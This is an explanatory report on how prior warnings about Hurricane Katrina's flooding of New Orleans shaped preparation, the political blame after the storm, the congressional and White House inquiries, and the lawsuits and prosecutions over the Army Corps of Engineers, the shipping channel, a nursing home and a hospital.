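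In *The Ostrich Paradox*, Robert Meyer and Howard Kunreuther trace poor preparation to common biases. Econlife's *We Saw It Coming* (2020) lists several of them, including ignoring long-term consequences, forgetting past disasters quickly and leaving things as they are. The history of the levees fits this description. Congress acted quickly after Hurricane Betsy, but the levees' completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008.

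Interest in flood protection may also have faded quickly after Katrina. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern, according to surveys cited by Healy and Malhotra. The earlier survey allowed two answers and the later figure counts only one, which may explain part of the drop. Some repairs had been finished by then.

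A near miss can alarm people or reassure them. Hurricane Georges alarmed Louisiana's emergency planners enough that they began the Pam project, but residents could conclude from it that storms always turn away and evacuating is a waste of time.

Biases that almost everyone shares cannot fully explain why some people acted and others did not. State planners and FEMA's regional staff pressed for a hurricane plan, while FEMA headquarters repeatedly refused to pay for it. Both groups faced the same threat and had much of the same information, but their budgets and responsibilities differed.

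### A defence of the officials

Officials could reasonably argue that a flood in New Orleans was one of many possible disasters and that the hurricane warnings did not include a date. If the yearly chance of the flood was between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100, an official who postponed preparations for a year had at least a 99% chance of seeing no flood that year.

The largest remedies were also hard to justify on the figures available. If a catastrophic flood would cause $100 billion in damage, the lower of the estimates a New Orleans insurance executive gave in 2002, the expected loss is about $333 million a year at an annual chance of 1 in 300, and $1 billion a year at 1 in 100. Interest at 4% on the $14 billion coastal plan would cost $560 million a year. At the lower risk, the avoided damage would not have covered the interest even if the plan had prevented the whole flood, which its supporters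 did not expect. At the higher risk, the plan would have had to prevent more than half of the expected loss to cover the interest.

This calculation leaves out deaths, damage from smaller storms and the value of the marshes to fisheries, all of which strengthen the case for the plan. It still shows why reasonable people could disagree about whether to spend $14 billion.

The defence is much weaker for the cheaper measures, none of which required anyone to know when the hurricane would come. Ebbert's boats would have helped in any flood, and the training that FEMA's response teams lacked would have helped in almost any disaster. The Pam follow-up session that FEMA dropped needed only $15,000, and gates on two of the drainage canals would have been cheaper than higher floodwalls.

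The federal government had money for preparedness but spent much of it on protection against terrorism, which the country had just experienced. According to Healy and Malhotra, federal spending on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to 53 cents in the three years before the 2004 election. When grants to fire departments are included, most of which were related to terrorism, the total rose from $1.75 to $3.55.

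### What changed after Hurricane Ivan

The clearest improvement before Katrina was in evacuation by road. In September 2004, two months after the Pam exercise, Hurricane Ivan threatened New Orleans before coming ashore in Alabama. Hundreds of thousands of people left the area, and many spent hours in traffic. Louisiana revised its evacuation plan before the next hurricane season. The new plan moved people out in stages, beginning with those nearest the coast, and opened more inbound lanes to outbound traffic, including on routes into Mississippi. Traffic moved much better when Katrina approached a year later.

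The timing suggests that Hurricane Ivan itself led officials to change the evacuation plan. Schleifstein and McQuaid had described the slow drive out of the city during Hurricane Georges in a newspaper series in June 2002, but drivers were still stuck in traffic in 2004. The Pam exercise is also an unlikely cause, because its organisers left out evacuation before landfall. The newspaper articles may have persuaded more people to leave, or made officials more willing to change the plan, but nobody has measured either effect.

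The traffic jams were also easier to fix than the lack of transport for people without cars. The state already controlled the highways, and every driver could see that the old plan had failed. A bus evacuation needed vehicles and drivers from several organisations. Ivan turned away before the city had to rescue the people who had stayed behind, so the lack of transport was less visible.

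## How did the earlier warnings change who was blamed?

On 1 September 2005, three days after the flood began, President George W. Bush said on ABC's *Good Morning America*, "I don't think anybody anticipated the breach of the levees." He also said in the interview that he hoped people would not "play politics" during a natural disaster, according to ABC News' *Bush Says Focus Must Be on People* (2005).

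The first replies to Bush's remark appeared within hours. A writer at Salon (2005) searched the web for about five minutes and printed three news clips. In one, from the day of landfall, the Associated Press reported that experts had warned for years that the levees could not withstand a direct hit by a Category 5 hurricane. The other two were published after the flood but recalled earlier warnings, including one from Ivor van Heerden of Louisiana State University. Salon and The American Prospect's *Remember this?* compared Bush's remark with one that Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, made after the attacks of 11 September 2001. She said she didn't think anybody could have predicted that hijackers would use an aeroplane as a missile, but reporters later found government documents that had raised the possibility.

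The next day *Columbia Journalism Review* reprinted passages from warnings that *The Times-Picayune*, NPR and *The New York Times* had run in 2002. It also quoted Tim Rutten, a *Los Angeles Times* media critic, who wrote that politics may have failed the people of New Orleans but their newspaper had not. The old articles were therefore used both to blame the government and to defend the press.

The earlier warnings did not contradict Bush as directly as they seemed to. He had denied only that anyone expected the levees to break, while journalists had shown that many people expected the flood. Salon's writer allowed that Bush might be distinguishing a breach from water running over the levees. None of the three clips mentioned a breach, and the passage that Columbia Journalism Review chose from "Washing Away" described lake water "pouring over the levees".

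Other officials made broader claims. Michael Chertoff, the homeland security secretary, said the combination of catastrophes had exceeded the planners' foresight "and maybe anybody's foresight". In October he told the House inquiry that officials had gone into the weekend before landfall with warnings that the storm was potentially "the nightmare scenario" people had discussed for years.

### The president's first explanation

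On 12 September, a reporter in New Orleans asked Bush whether officials had misinformed him. Bush said no, according to the official transcript in Public Papers of the Presidents, *Remarks on the Aftermath of Hurricane Katrina and an Exchange With Reporters* (2005). He said his earlier remark had referred to "a sense of relaxation" on the Monday, when people said the city had dodged a bullet. He had thought so too, he said, because he was hearing it from others, "probably over the airways". He added that "of course, there were plans in case the levee had been breached."

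Some news reports on the Monday described a near miss, so the president was not alone in his relief. But Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the press, pointed out in *Media gave Bush free pass for repeating false "dodged a bullet" claim* (2005) that by Tuesday the *Los Angeles Times* had reported a levee break on Monday morning.

The explanation also fits poorly with the word "anticipated", since anyone relieved that the levees had held must have thought they might fail. And Bush was right that plans existed. One scenario in the Corps' August 2000 drainage plan, quoted in *A Failure of Initiative*, included severe erosion of the levees "and perhaps complete breaches" after water overtopped them.

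### What reached the White House, and when

For the rest of 2005, critics could show that experts had warned of a flood, but not that anyone had told the White House the levees might break. Salon's *A hole in the president's Katrina defense* (January 2006) made this distinction when a government analysis provided evidence that the White House had been told.

The National Infrastructure Simulation and Analysis Center, part of DHS, wrote the 41-page damage assessment that reached the White House hours before landfall. The analysts wrote that any storm of Category 4 or above would "likely lead to severe flooding and/or levee breaching" and could leave New Orleans under water for weeks or months. They mentioned possible levee failures along Lake Pontchartrain, according to The Irish Times' *Washington knew about Hurricane Katrina's likely impact*. ABC News' *Documents Show Katrina Warnings Ignored*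 (2006) puts their damage estimate at $10 billion to $14 billion, about a tenth of the eventual cost.

ABC News also reported that federal agencies had predicted breaches at least 48 hours before landfall. But the FEMA slide it quoted from 27 August mentioned only that the surge "could greatly overtop levees". The House inquiry's log of White House documents, an appendix to *A Failure of Initiative*, has no warnings of a breach before 28 August. Most of the recipients in the log were staff of the Homeland Security Council, the White House unit that coordinates domestic security. The table gives the main messages in Central time, assuming that the log's earlier entries use Eastern time, as its later ones do.

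| Time | Message | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 28 August, 10:59 a.m. | If a levee is breached, draining the city will take three to six months | Homeland Security Council staff |
| Sunday, about 11 a.m. | Forecasters cannot tell whether water will top the levees | President Bush and others on a video call |
| Sunday, 11:32 a.m. | DHS expects a surge of over 20 feet and breached levees | Homeland Security Council staff |
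| Monday 29 August, 12:47 a.m. | Severe flooding, breaches or both are likely in a Category 4 storm | White House Situation Room |
| Monday, 10:13 a.m. | A levee has broken and water is rising in the Lower Ninth Ward | Senior White House aides |
| Monday, 1:20 p.m. | No levee failures reported | Homeland Security Council staff |
| Monday, 5:13 p.m. | Preliminary reports indicate no breach | Homeland Security Council staff |
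| Monday, 11:02 p.m. | A FEMA official has seen a quarter-mile breach near the 17th Street Canal | White House |
| Tuesday 30 August, 5:33 a.m. | DHS confirms breaches on two canals | White House |

The contradictory reports on Monday afternoon are the best evidence for the White House's account of that day. A FEMA official, Marty Bahamonde, had seen the breach from a helicopter, but according to *A Failure of Initiative*, the White House did not treat his sighting as confirmed until the DHS report arrived about 11 hours later. On Friday, Bush still believed that the levees had broken on Tuesday.

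Michael Brown, FEMA's director, said he had told Joe Hagin, the president's deputy chief of staff, about the 17th Street breach by 6 p.m. on Monday. Hagin was travelling with Bush. PoliBlogger's *Via the NYT* quotes a *New York Times* article from February 2006 in which White House officials confirmed that the report of the break had reached them by midnight. On the day the article appeared, the White House (2006) published a rebuttal insisting that Bush had been closely monitoring the storm and denying the newspaper's statement that he was on holiday.

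### The video of the Sunday briefing

The argument about breaches peaked on 1 March 2006, when the Associated Press released a video of the briefing Bush had joined from his Texas ranch on 28 August. The Associated Press' *Video shows Bush, others knew risks* reported in its opening sentence that officials had warned the president that the storm "could breach levees". The footage supported most of the article but not that phrase.

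Max Mayfield of the National Hurricane Center had told officials that no model could predict whether the levees would be "topped or not", but that it was "obviously a very, very grave concern". He advised officials in Louisiana to consider sending anyone who couldn't leave to the upper floors of tall buildings.

Brown said he feared "a catastrophe within a catastrophe", partly because there might be too few medical and rescue teams to help people at the Superdome. Bush asked no questions and assured the states that the federal government was "fully prepared" to help during the storm and would afterwards move in whatever resources it had.

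The Washington Times (2006) attacked the Associated Press article the next day. The newspaper agreed that officials had warned Bush at length about the surge and water topping the levees, but found no warning of a breach on the tapes. The Associated Press conceded the point on Friday 3 March. Its *Clarification* explained that the Corps reserves the word "breach" for a hole in a levee, and that the article should have said officials warned Bush about water overrunning the levees. CBS News had put the same opening sentence on its website and did not hear about the correction until its own media writer asked about it, according to its *CBSNews.com Clarifies Levees Story*.

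The White House had already responded in *Setting the Record Straight* (2006). Trent Duffy, a deputy press secretary, said reporters had been allowed to watch Bush's part of the briefing and that Congress had received the full transcript the previous autumn. The statement also quoted from the next day's call, held while the storm was passing, in which Brown told colleagues that Bush was "asking about reports of breaches" and asking good questions. Several floodwalls had already failed when Governor Kathleen Blanco said on the same call that, as far as she knew, the levee had not broken, though that could change.

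Scott McClellan, the press secretary, had offered another defence in February, arguing that the cause of the flooding was secondary. He said some reports had described water overtopping the levees and others had described it breaking through, but the White House knew the city was flooding and was focused on saving lives. The cause still mattered to rescuers, who needed to know whether the water would keep rising.

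### Did the difference between overtopping and a breach matter?

Bush's defenders thought the Associated Press had got the most important fact wrong. Brit Hume of Fox News argued that overtopping a levee causes some flooding, whereas in a breach the whole levee gives way. He added that the models discussed at the briefing had predicted relatively little flooding in New Orleans. By then, according to Media Matters' *NBC, Fox uncritically reported new White House explanation for Bush levee claim* (2006), the administration was also saying that officials had warned Bush only about overtopping. Bush had given a different explanation in September.

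In another Media Matters article, *AP's clarification on Katrina levee breaches ignored key facts*, Maloy replied that the news agency had left out the DHS analysis. Engineers had also found that overtopping caused many of the breaches, so a warning about overtopping was partly a warning about breaches. Maloy's claim that the DHS warning came from the Hurricane Pam exercise is weaker, because Pam's planners had left breaches out of their scenario.

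The CBS writer thought an overtopped levee had "effectively failed in its purpose". Six Democratic senators, including Lieberman, wrote that overtopping threatened the city as much as breaches did, and concluded that "the President was wrong."

Hume was right that much less water would have come in if the walls had stayed standing. But before 2005 nearly everyone who described New Orleans under 20 feet of water was describing the result of a surge coming over the levees. An official who knew those predictions had no reason to be reassured by a warning of overtopping. The two warnings also called for much the same response. Ray Seed, who led the Berkeley engineers' investigation, told ABC News that two days' notice was too short to do anything about the levees, because "the die was cast". He thought the government could have used the time to move more resources into place and "massively" improve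 FEMA's response.

Whether Bush was wrong to say that he didn't think "anybody" had anticipated the levee breaches depends on who he meant. Taken literally, the statement was false, since the Corps had considered breaches in 2000 and DHS staff predicted them the day before landfall. If he meant his own White House, the log shows that its staff had received those predictions. If he meant that nobody had told him personally, no published document contradicts him. He was asking about reports of breaches by Monday morning, but that doesn't show he had expected them.

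Senate investigators could not settle the matter because the White House withheld much of the evidence. It first gave them almost 4,000 pages, nearly all already public, and later two briefings from a deputy adviser. It refused interviews with the officials they asked for. It also told other agencies not to disclose their dealings with the White House, and later relaxed that rule only for junior staff. Blanco's office, by contrast, handed over more than 8,000 pages, including her emails, and allowed interviews with all six staff members the investigators requested. Lieberman wanted to subpoena the White House, but Susan Collins, the Republican who chaired the committee, disagreed.

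As a result, the public learned much more about the governor's decisions than about the president's. This may have affected how the inquiries divided the blame, though it also made the White House seem to be hiding something.

### How three inquiries used the same warnings

The House, the White House and the Senate each published a report on Katrina in 2006. All three accepted that people had predicted a catastrophic hurricane in New Orleans, but they drew different conclusions from those predictions.

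The Republican-dominated House committee published its report, *A Failure of Initiative*, on 15 February. It chose the title as a contrast with the commission on the 2001 attacks, which had considered a failure of imagination the most important cause. According to the report's summary, officials had no need to imagine Katrina, because it "had been predicted in theory for many years" and forecasters had tracked it with startling accuracy. The same page states that "no one anticipated the degree and scope of the destruction", even though many people could and should have. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless the committee meant that officials had read the predictions without believing them.

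The committee used the warnings mainly to fault Chertoff. Two days before landfall, the National Weather Service was forecasting a Category 4 or 5 hurricane at New Orleans, and planners had worked out what such a storm would do. The committee therefore thought Chertoff should have declared a national incident by that Saturday, gathered senior officials from the main agencies to plan ahead, and ordered help sent before the states asked for it. White House staff had pressed for that meeting over the weekend, but Chertoff did not call it until about 36 hours after landfall.

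The committee was gentler with Bush. It said his remark about the levees was not what one would expect from a president with a senior disaster professional advising him, and concluded that he had probably received inadequate advice. This shifted part of the blame from Bush to his advisers. The committee also criticised Blanco and Mayor Ray Nagin for ordering a mandatory evacuation too late, and Congress for its poor oversight.

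The committee's chapter on the levees cites *Scientific American*, *National Geographic* and a November 2004 article by Shirley Laska of the University of New Orleans. Laska imagined that Hurricane Ivan had hit the city that September and filled it with up to 20 feet of water. The committee presented these sources as evidence that the danger of "overtopping or breaching" was well known, but Laska and most of the others had described overtopping rather than breaches. The committee's best evidence on breaches was the Corps' drainage plan.

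The White House published its own review, *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina* (2006), eight days later. Frances Townsend, Bush's homeland security adviser, presented its findings. The reviewers put the history of the warnings in a box headed "Worst Case Scenario" and acknowledged that many experts "had known and feared" such a hurricane for years. The box covers the Hurricane Pam exercise and a 2000 Corps model that showed more than 20 feet of water in the city. The reviewers made little use of this history in judging individual officials. They cautioned that events look simple "with the clarity of hindsight". They set out to find weaknesses in the system and made 125 recommendations.

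The reviewers left out state and local governments' performance because Bush had asked them to study only the federal response. They wrote that the size of the storm did not justify poor preparation. But WUTC's *White House Report* (2006) noted that they stopped short of assigning blame the way the House had, and that they included a 20-page section called "What Went Right". A caution about hindsight is reasonable for decisions officials made within hours, on contradictory reports. It is less convincing for FEMA's refusals to pay for planning, because the predictions were already in writing.

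The Senate committee gave the warnings the most prominence. Its staff interviewed more than 325 witnesses and reviewed over 838,000 pages. The summary of *Hurricane Katrina* lists four main causes of the failure, and the first is that officials ignored long-term warnings and neglected to prepare. The committee spread the blame widely:

- Blanco and Nagin knew their resources were too small but did not tell the federal government clearly what they needed.
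- Louisiana's transportation secretary ignored his duty to find vehicles.
- Chertoff accepted reassurances without questioning them.
- Brown lacked the leadership skills for the job and deliberately avoided communicating with Chertoff, his superior.

The committee concluded in *Government Response*, the chapter on the White House's role, that White House officials "knew or should have known" that Katrina could become the long-feared disaster. The missing documents mattered less under this standard because the committee did not need to prove what Bush had read. The planning in Louisiana and the weekend's forecasts were enough to show what his staff ought to have understood. The committee also credited Bush with declaring an emergency before landfall, which presidents rarely do, and with urging Blanco to order an evacuation. Lieberman and colleagues pointed out that Blanco and Nagin had already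 decided to order one, since Bush called just before the news conference at which they announced it.

The six Democrats went further than the rest of the committee and blamed Bush directly for failing to lead. Party may explain this difference, but members of both parties also used the warnings against officials of their own party. The Republican majority in the House criticised a Republican cabinet secretary, and the Democratic senators signed a report that faulted a Democratic governor and mayor.

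### What happened to the officials

Brown was the first to lose his job. Chertoff had put him in charge of coordinating federal help on the evening of Tuesday 30 August, although Brown had not taken the training for that role. On Friday 2 September, while thousands of people were still waiting for help in New Orleans, Bush told him, "Brownie, you're doing a heck of a job." Chertoff soon replaced him as coordinator with Thad Allen, a Coast Guard vice admiral, and Brown resigned from FEMA under pressure on 12 September. The same day, Bush told reporters that there would be plenty of time for "the blame game".

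Brown then used the warnings to defend himself. He testified that he had warned earlier about FEMA's weakness and that he had made about 30 calls to the president and senior aides over the weekend before landfall. When other officials blamed the confusion of the first days on the "fog of war", Brown told the Associated Press it had been "a fog of bureaucracy". His evidence helped the case against the White House, but it did not restore his reputation. Someone who says he saw the danger coming also has to explain what he did about it, and the Senate committee found that Brown had not positioned enough people and equipment before the storm.

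The warnings did not lead to a general removal of officials. Chertoff stayed in office until Bush's presidency ended. New Orleans voters re-elected Nagin in May 2006, and Blanco decided not to run again in 2007. If officials had lost office for knowing about the predictions, Chertoff and Nagin should have been at least as vulnerable as Brown.

Bush accepted responsibility for the federal failures in a speech from New Orleans in mid-September, saying that he was "responsible for the problem, and for the solution". His approval ratings were already falling before the storm, largely because of the war in Iraq, and were lower still by the end of the year. Comparing polls from before and after Katrina therefore cannot show how much the flood reduced his support. It is even harder to separate the effect of the remark about the levees from that of the pictures of people waiting at the Superdome.

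President Bush was more involved in the preparations for Hurricane Rita, which approached three weeks after Katrina. He attended a briefing four days before it struck, announced that a Coast Guard admiral would coordinate the response from Texas, and went to the military's domestic headquarters in Colorado to follow the preparations. Lieberman and colleagues took this as proof that he could have done more before Katrina. It could equally show that living through Katrina did more to make him act than years of predictions had done to make his government act.

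### What research shows about blame

Malhotra and Kuo (2008), in *Attributing Blame*, used Katrina to study how people decide whom to blame when several governments fail at once. In a survey experiment, they asked Americans to rank seven officials by how much each deserved blame for the deaths and property damage in New Orleans. They randomly assigned respondents to see the officials' names alone or with their parties, their job titles or both. Respondents who saw the parties shifted blame towards officials of the party they opposed. Seeing the job titles led respondents to make more principled judgements, based on who had been responsible for what.

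Malhotra and Kuo assigned the information at random, so they could show that it changed people's answers. Their results also suggest that the argument over officials' duties affected whom people blamed. Many people did not know whether a mayor, a governor or FEMA was supposed to send the buses, and without that knowledge it was easy to assign blame by party instead.

*Shifting the Blame* (Maestas, Atkeson, Croom and colleagues, 2008) used survey data to study whether people blamed the state or the federal government. It linked their answers to how closely they followed the news and how the media presented the failure. Blame influenced which level of government people wanted to lead the response to future disasters. This is weaker evidence of causation than an experiment would give, because people choose how much news to watch, and those who follow it closely may differ in other ways.

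*Leadership Style, Crisis Response and Blame Management* (Boin, 't Hart, McConnell and colleagues, 2010) is a case study of how Bush's leadership style shaped his response to Katrina and to the criticism that followed. It can help explain why he handled the blame as he did, but a single case cannot show how much blame another president would have received.

These studies show that party, office and media use influence whom people blame, but none tested whether blame increases when people learn that experts had predicted the disaster. Researchers could have tested this by showing "Washing Away" to a random half of their respondents and comparing the two groups' answers. Proof of a warning might make an official look negligent, but if respondents learned that many people had known about it, they might blame each official only a little.

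## Did proof that the flood was foreseen make anyone legally liable?

Katrina's victims could easily show that experts had predicted a flood, and one judge found that the Army Corps of Engineers had known for decades about a danger that led to the flooding of thousands of homes. But the federal government paid no damages in any of the main lawsuits over the levees and the shipping channel east of the city.

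In negligence law, harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position should have expected that kind of harm, even without knowing when, exactly how or to whom it would happen. For example, someone who leaves a cellar door open on a busy pavement should expect a person to fall in. An undated warning can therefore be good evidence that harm was foreseeable.

Besides showing that the harm was foreseeable, the injured person must show that the defendant had a duty to take care, failed to take reasonable care (a "breach of duty") and caused the harm. Even someone who proves all of this will lose if the defendant is immune. People can sue the US government only where Congress allows it. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets them sue over federal employees' carelessness on roughly the terms that state law applies to private people, but it has exceptions. An older flood law gives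 the government further immunity.

### The canal floodwalls

The floodwalls on the drainage canals had failed before the water reached their design level, so the victims seemed to have a strong case. Their suit led to about 489,000 claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit over Katrina levee breaks tossed*. Stanwood Duval, a federal district judge in New Orleans, dismissed the suit in January 2008, before any trial.

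At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. According to the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order and Reasons* (2008), some concerned warnings specific to the 17th Street Canal. In 1981 engineers working for the city's water board reported that the levee's safety margin was below the Corps' requirement at three of the six places tested. The board wanted to dredge the canal so it could carry more rainwater, and the Corps gave it a permit in 1984 despite what the plaintiffs described as numerous signs that the land side of the levee could blow out.

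Duval also recounted that, after a field test in 1985, the Corps concluded it could save money by driving the steel sheets under its floodwalls less deeply. He saw strong evidence that this had contributed to the failures.

The lawsuit failed despite this because, under the Flood Control Act of 1928, the United States has "no liability of any kind" for damage from floods or flood waters "at any place". Congress passed the Act after the Mississippi flood of 1927, when the federal government was taking on a huge flood-control program and did not want to pay for flood damage as well as construction.

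Courts had already narrowed this immunity. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, flood victims sued over the Mississippi River Gulf Outlet, the same shipping channel that people blamed after Katrina. In 1971 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana, let the suit proceed because the 1928 Act's immunity did not cover negligence unconnected with flood control. The victims lost in 1977 because they had not proved negligence. In a 2001 case about a pistachio farm damaged by water from a federal canal, the Supreme Court held that immunity depends on the character of the water and the purpose of its release, so a canal's link to a flood control project is not enough to confer it.

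These exceptions did not help the canal plaintiffs, because the floodwalls were flood control works that had failed to hold back a flood. Even the claim about the dredging permit failed. Congress had made the canals part of the hurricane protection project in the early 1990s, when it sided with the local boards that wanted higher walls. Duval thought the Act probably would not have covered the permit if the canals had stayed outside the project. He also ruled that issuing the permit was a policy judgement, which a separate exception protected from lawsuits.

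The Corps' prior knowledge therefore did not affect the result. Duval complained that under the Act "gross incompetence receives the same treatment as simple mistake", and wrote that the government was still not free from "posterity's judgment".

### What the Corps knew about the shipping channel

The claims over the shipping channel survived because the channel was built for ships. Duval compared it to a Navy vessel that loses control and crashes through a levee. The cause of that flood would be outside the flood control project, even though the levee is part of it.

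He heard the case without a jury over 19 days. He had already ruled that the channel's original design was a protected policy choice, so the trial was about how the Corps had maintained and operated it. The Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2009) relied heavily on the Corps' own documents:

| Year | What the Corps knew or did |
|---|---|
| 1958 | Its geologists report that soft clay along the route may flow sideways into the channel. |
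| 1959 | Its designers expect waves to erode the banks but include no protection in the budget. |
| 1967 | Its chief approves rock protection for the south bank, next to the levee. |
| 1983 | A senior engineer in New Orleans calls the need for that protection "critical". |
| 1986 | Contractors finish the south bank. |
| 1988 | A report warns that the bank beside Lake Borgne is "dangerously close to being breached", which would expose developed land to hurricanes. |
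| 1993 | Contractors finish about three miles of protection on the north bank. |

By 2005 the channel was 1,970 feet wide on average, three times its authorised width. Duval accepted the plaintiffs' explanation of how the widening had destroyed the levee beside it. As ships' waves eroded the bank, the soft clay under the levee squeezed out towards the channel and the levee sank. The wind also had more open water over which to build waves, and less vegetation remained to slow them. Robert Bea, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, compared two neighbouring stretches of levee with similar soil and height. The one behind a belt of plants survived heavy overtopping, while the bare one was almost completely destroyed.

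The Corps had compared the cost of protecting the banks with the cost of dredging the eroded soil, but it did not assign a value to lives or property in its studies. It also had not told Congress specifically that the channel endangered people. The government pointed out that some Louisiana congressmen had known about the problems. Duval thought this general knowledge did not release the Corps from its duty to explain the danger in detail, since "funding only comes with knowledge".

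This ruling rested mostly on the Corps' prior knowledge of the danger. That knowledge showed that the harm was foreseeable and that the Corps had been careless for decades. It also helped Duval reject the claim that the delay was a policy decision, because he thought engineers who recognise a serious danger to the public have a professional duty to deal with it.

Yet two of the plaintiffs, Norman and Monica Robinson, lost. They lived in New Orleans East and blamed their flooding on the funnel formed where the channel meets another waterway. A 1966 study for the Corps had found that the channel had almost no effect on the surge from large, slow-rising storms, and measurements from Hurricane Camille supported that finding. Critics had challenged the study in 1972, but Duval did not find the Corps unreasonable for relying on it. The Robinsons' house would also have had about six feet of water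 even if the channel had kept its original dimensions.

Another couple, Anthony and Lucille Franz, won only part of their claim. Duval found that water from the Industrial Canal had wrecked their house before water from the shipping-channel levee arrived and ruined their belongings upstairs, so they could recover damages for the belongings but not the house. He awarded five plaintiffs almost $720,000 in total, according to JURIST's *Federal judge finds Army Corps of Engineers liable for Katrina damage* (2009). The Los Angeles Times' *Judge says U.S. liable in Katrina* reported that the ruling could lead to billions of dollars in other claims.

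The findings on causation are less secure than those on what the Corps knew. Bea had co-led the Berkeley investigation of the levees, so his testimony was not fully independent of it. The Corps argued that water running over the top had eroded the levee from behind, which would have required the surge to peak at about 7:30 a.m. Duval preferred the plaintiffs' time of 8:30, which matched a lockmaster's observations. LSU Law's *Katrina Levee Breach Liability District Study Guide* notes that the government relied mainly on immunity and offered only limited expert evidence on the facts. With a stronger factual defense, the findings might have been different.

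### Two opposite decisions in 2012

On 2 March 2012, a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit upheld Duval's ruling, as JURIST's *Fifth Circuit rules Army Corps of Engineers liable for Katrina damage* (2012) reported. The government asked for a rehearing, and on 24 September the same judges withdrew their opinion and ruled for the government. Judge Jerry Smith wrote both opinions. Robert Verchick's *Fifth Circuit's Reversal on Katrina Litigation Leaves Flood Victims Gasping for Air* (2012) called the change a "breathless hairpin turn".

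The second opinion in *In re Katrina Canal Breaches Litigation* (Smith, 2012) still held that the 1928 Act did not cover the shipping channel, because dredging a channel for ships is not flood control, but the government won under the discretionary-function exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act. The exception protects a decision if federal employees had a choice and the choice was of a kind that could involve social, economic or political considerations. It applies "whether or not the discretion involved be abused", so a careless choice can still be immune. Congress intended the exception to keep judges from reconsidering government policy in damages suits.

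It is hard to tell a policy choice from a technical mistake. Duval had relied on a 1955 Supreme Court case about a lighthouse. The Coast Guard could choose whether to run the lighthouse, but once it did, it had to take care to keep the lamp working. Duval thought the Corps was likewise free to decide whether to build a channel, but not to let the channel destroy the neighbouring levee. The plaintiffs told the Fifth Circuit that the delay in protecting the banks was a scientific error, which the exception would not cover.

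Smith disagreed. The Corps had reason to consider the cost of the rocks and alternatives such as dredging or raising the levee. Its actual reasons were "varied and sometimes unknown", but they did not matter under the exception. The government only had to show that the decision was "susceptible to policy analysis", not that anyone had done that analysis.

Duval had also found that the Corps broke a federal law requiring it to report the channel's environmental effects. He thought the exception therefore did not apply, since officials have no discretion to ignore a legal duty. Smith replied that the law required the Corps to gather and publish information but left the final decision to the Corps.

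This approach greatly reduced the value of the warnings as evidence. Duval had treated decades of studies without action as proof of negligence. On appeal, much of the same record helped the government because it showed that the Corps had several options to weigh. An agency can therefore know about a danger, delay for years and remain immune if no rule required a specific action.

In a law journal article, Christopher Dyess criticised the court for applying the exception so broadly. Applying it too narrowly is also a risk. Almost every public work could be safer if the government spent more on it, and without some protection judges would end up setting budgets. But the Corps had approved protection for the south bank in 1967 and took 19 years to finish it. That looks more like failing to carry out a policy than choosing one, so Duval's lighthouse comparison seems to fit better, at least for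 that bank.

### The claim that the flood was a taking

Property owners also brought a claim that did not require them to prove negligence. Under the US Constitution's Fifth Amendment, the government must pay when it takes private property for public use. Flooding land can count as a taking, even if the water later drains away. In *St. Bernard Parish v. United States*, the parish government and other owners argued that the construction, operation and neglect of the shipping channel amounted to a temporary taking of their property.

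The Court of Federal Claims, which hears such cases against the government, agreed and awarded $5.46 million. In April 2018 the Federal Circuit, a different appeals court from the Fifth, reversed. The owners had based their claim on both what the government did and what it failed to do, according to Justia's *St. Bernard Parish Government v. United States* (2018). The court concluded that the government "cannot be liable on a takings theory for inaction", as quoted on the blog Inverse Condemnation, so the failure to maintain the channel could not support their claim.

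That left the construction and operation of the channel, where the owners lost on causation. They had to compare the flood with what would have happened without any of the relevant government works, including the levees, but they had considered the harm from the channel without allowing for the protection from the levees. If the channel added three feet of water to a property but federal levees kept out four, the government's works as a whole would have reduced the flood by a foot, so they would not have taken the property.

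LSU Law's *Federal Circuit Rejects Court of Claims finding that MRGO Caused a Taking* goes further and disputes that the channel worsened the surge at all, arguing that the owners' models used outdated land heights. The Federal Circuit did not need to settle that question. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2018) opposed a further appeal, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

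Foreseeability also matters in takings law, where a court can ask whether the flood was the foreseeable result of government action. But even complete proof that the Corps foresaw the flood would not have made its inaction a taking or filled the gap in the evidence on causation.

Each of the two appeals rulings makes sense by itself, but together they left the owners with no remedy for the Corps' neglect of the banks. The Fifth Circuit treated the delay as a policy choice, which made the government immune from negligence claims over it. The Federal Circuit treated the delay as inaction, which could support at most a negligence claim, and the Fifth Circuit had barred those.

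### The nursing home and the hospital

Louisiana prosecuted two private citizens for failing to act on the warnings. Salvador and Mabel Mangano owned St. Rita's, a nursing home in St. Bernard Parish where 35 residents died in the flood. The state charged them with negligent homicide and cruelty to the infirm because they had not evacuated the home. Prosecutors emphasised the forecasts and said the couple had turned down the parish's offer of buses.

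The defence argued that moving frail people could also kill them, and that the parish had never made evacuation mandatory. It blamed the government for the flood, since the residents had survived the wind and died only when the federal levees failed. In September 2007 a jury acquitted the couple on all counts.

The government's failure to act on its own warnings helped the defence by offering another cause for the deaths and by making the couple's decision to stay look less extreme. If officials with far more information had not required nursing homes to evacuate, it was harder to call the owners criminally negligent for staying. Criminal negligence under Louisiana law requires a gross departure from reasonable care, which prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt.

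The defence's argument has logical limits, because two parties can both be careless and bad levees are a reason to evacuate a nursing home. The storm in Sunday's forecasts was also stronger than anything the Corps claimed the levees could withstand. Juries do not explain their verdicts, so nobody can say how much the argument about the levees influenced this one. Two years later, though, Duval's findings against the Corps supported the defence's account of why St. Bernard Parish had flooded.

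Dr Anna Pou had stayed with patients at Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans, where the power failed and rescue took days. In July 2006 the state arrested her and two nurses, and the attorney general accused them of killing four patients with morphine and a sedative. Pou denied this and said she had been trying to relieve suffering. A grand jury, which decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial, declined to indict her in July 2007.

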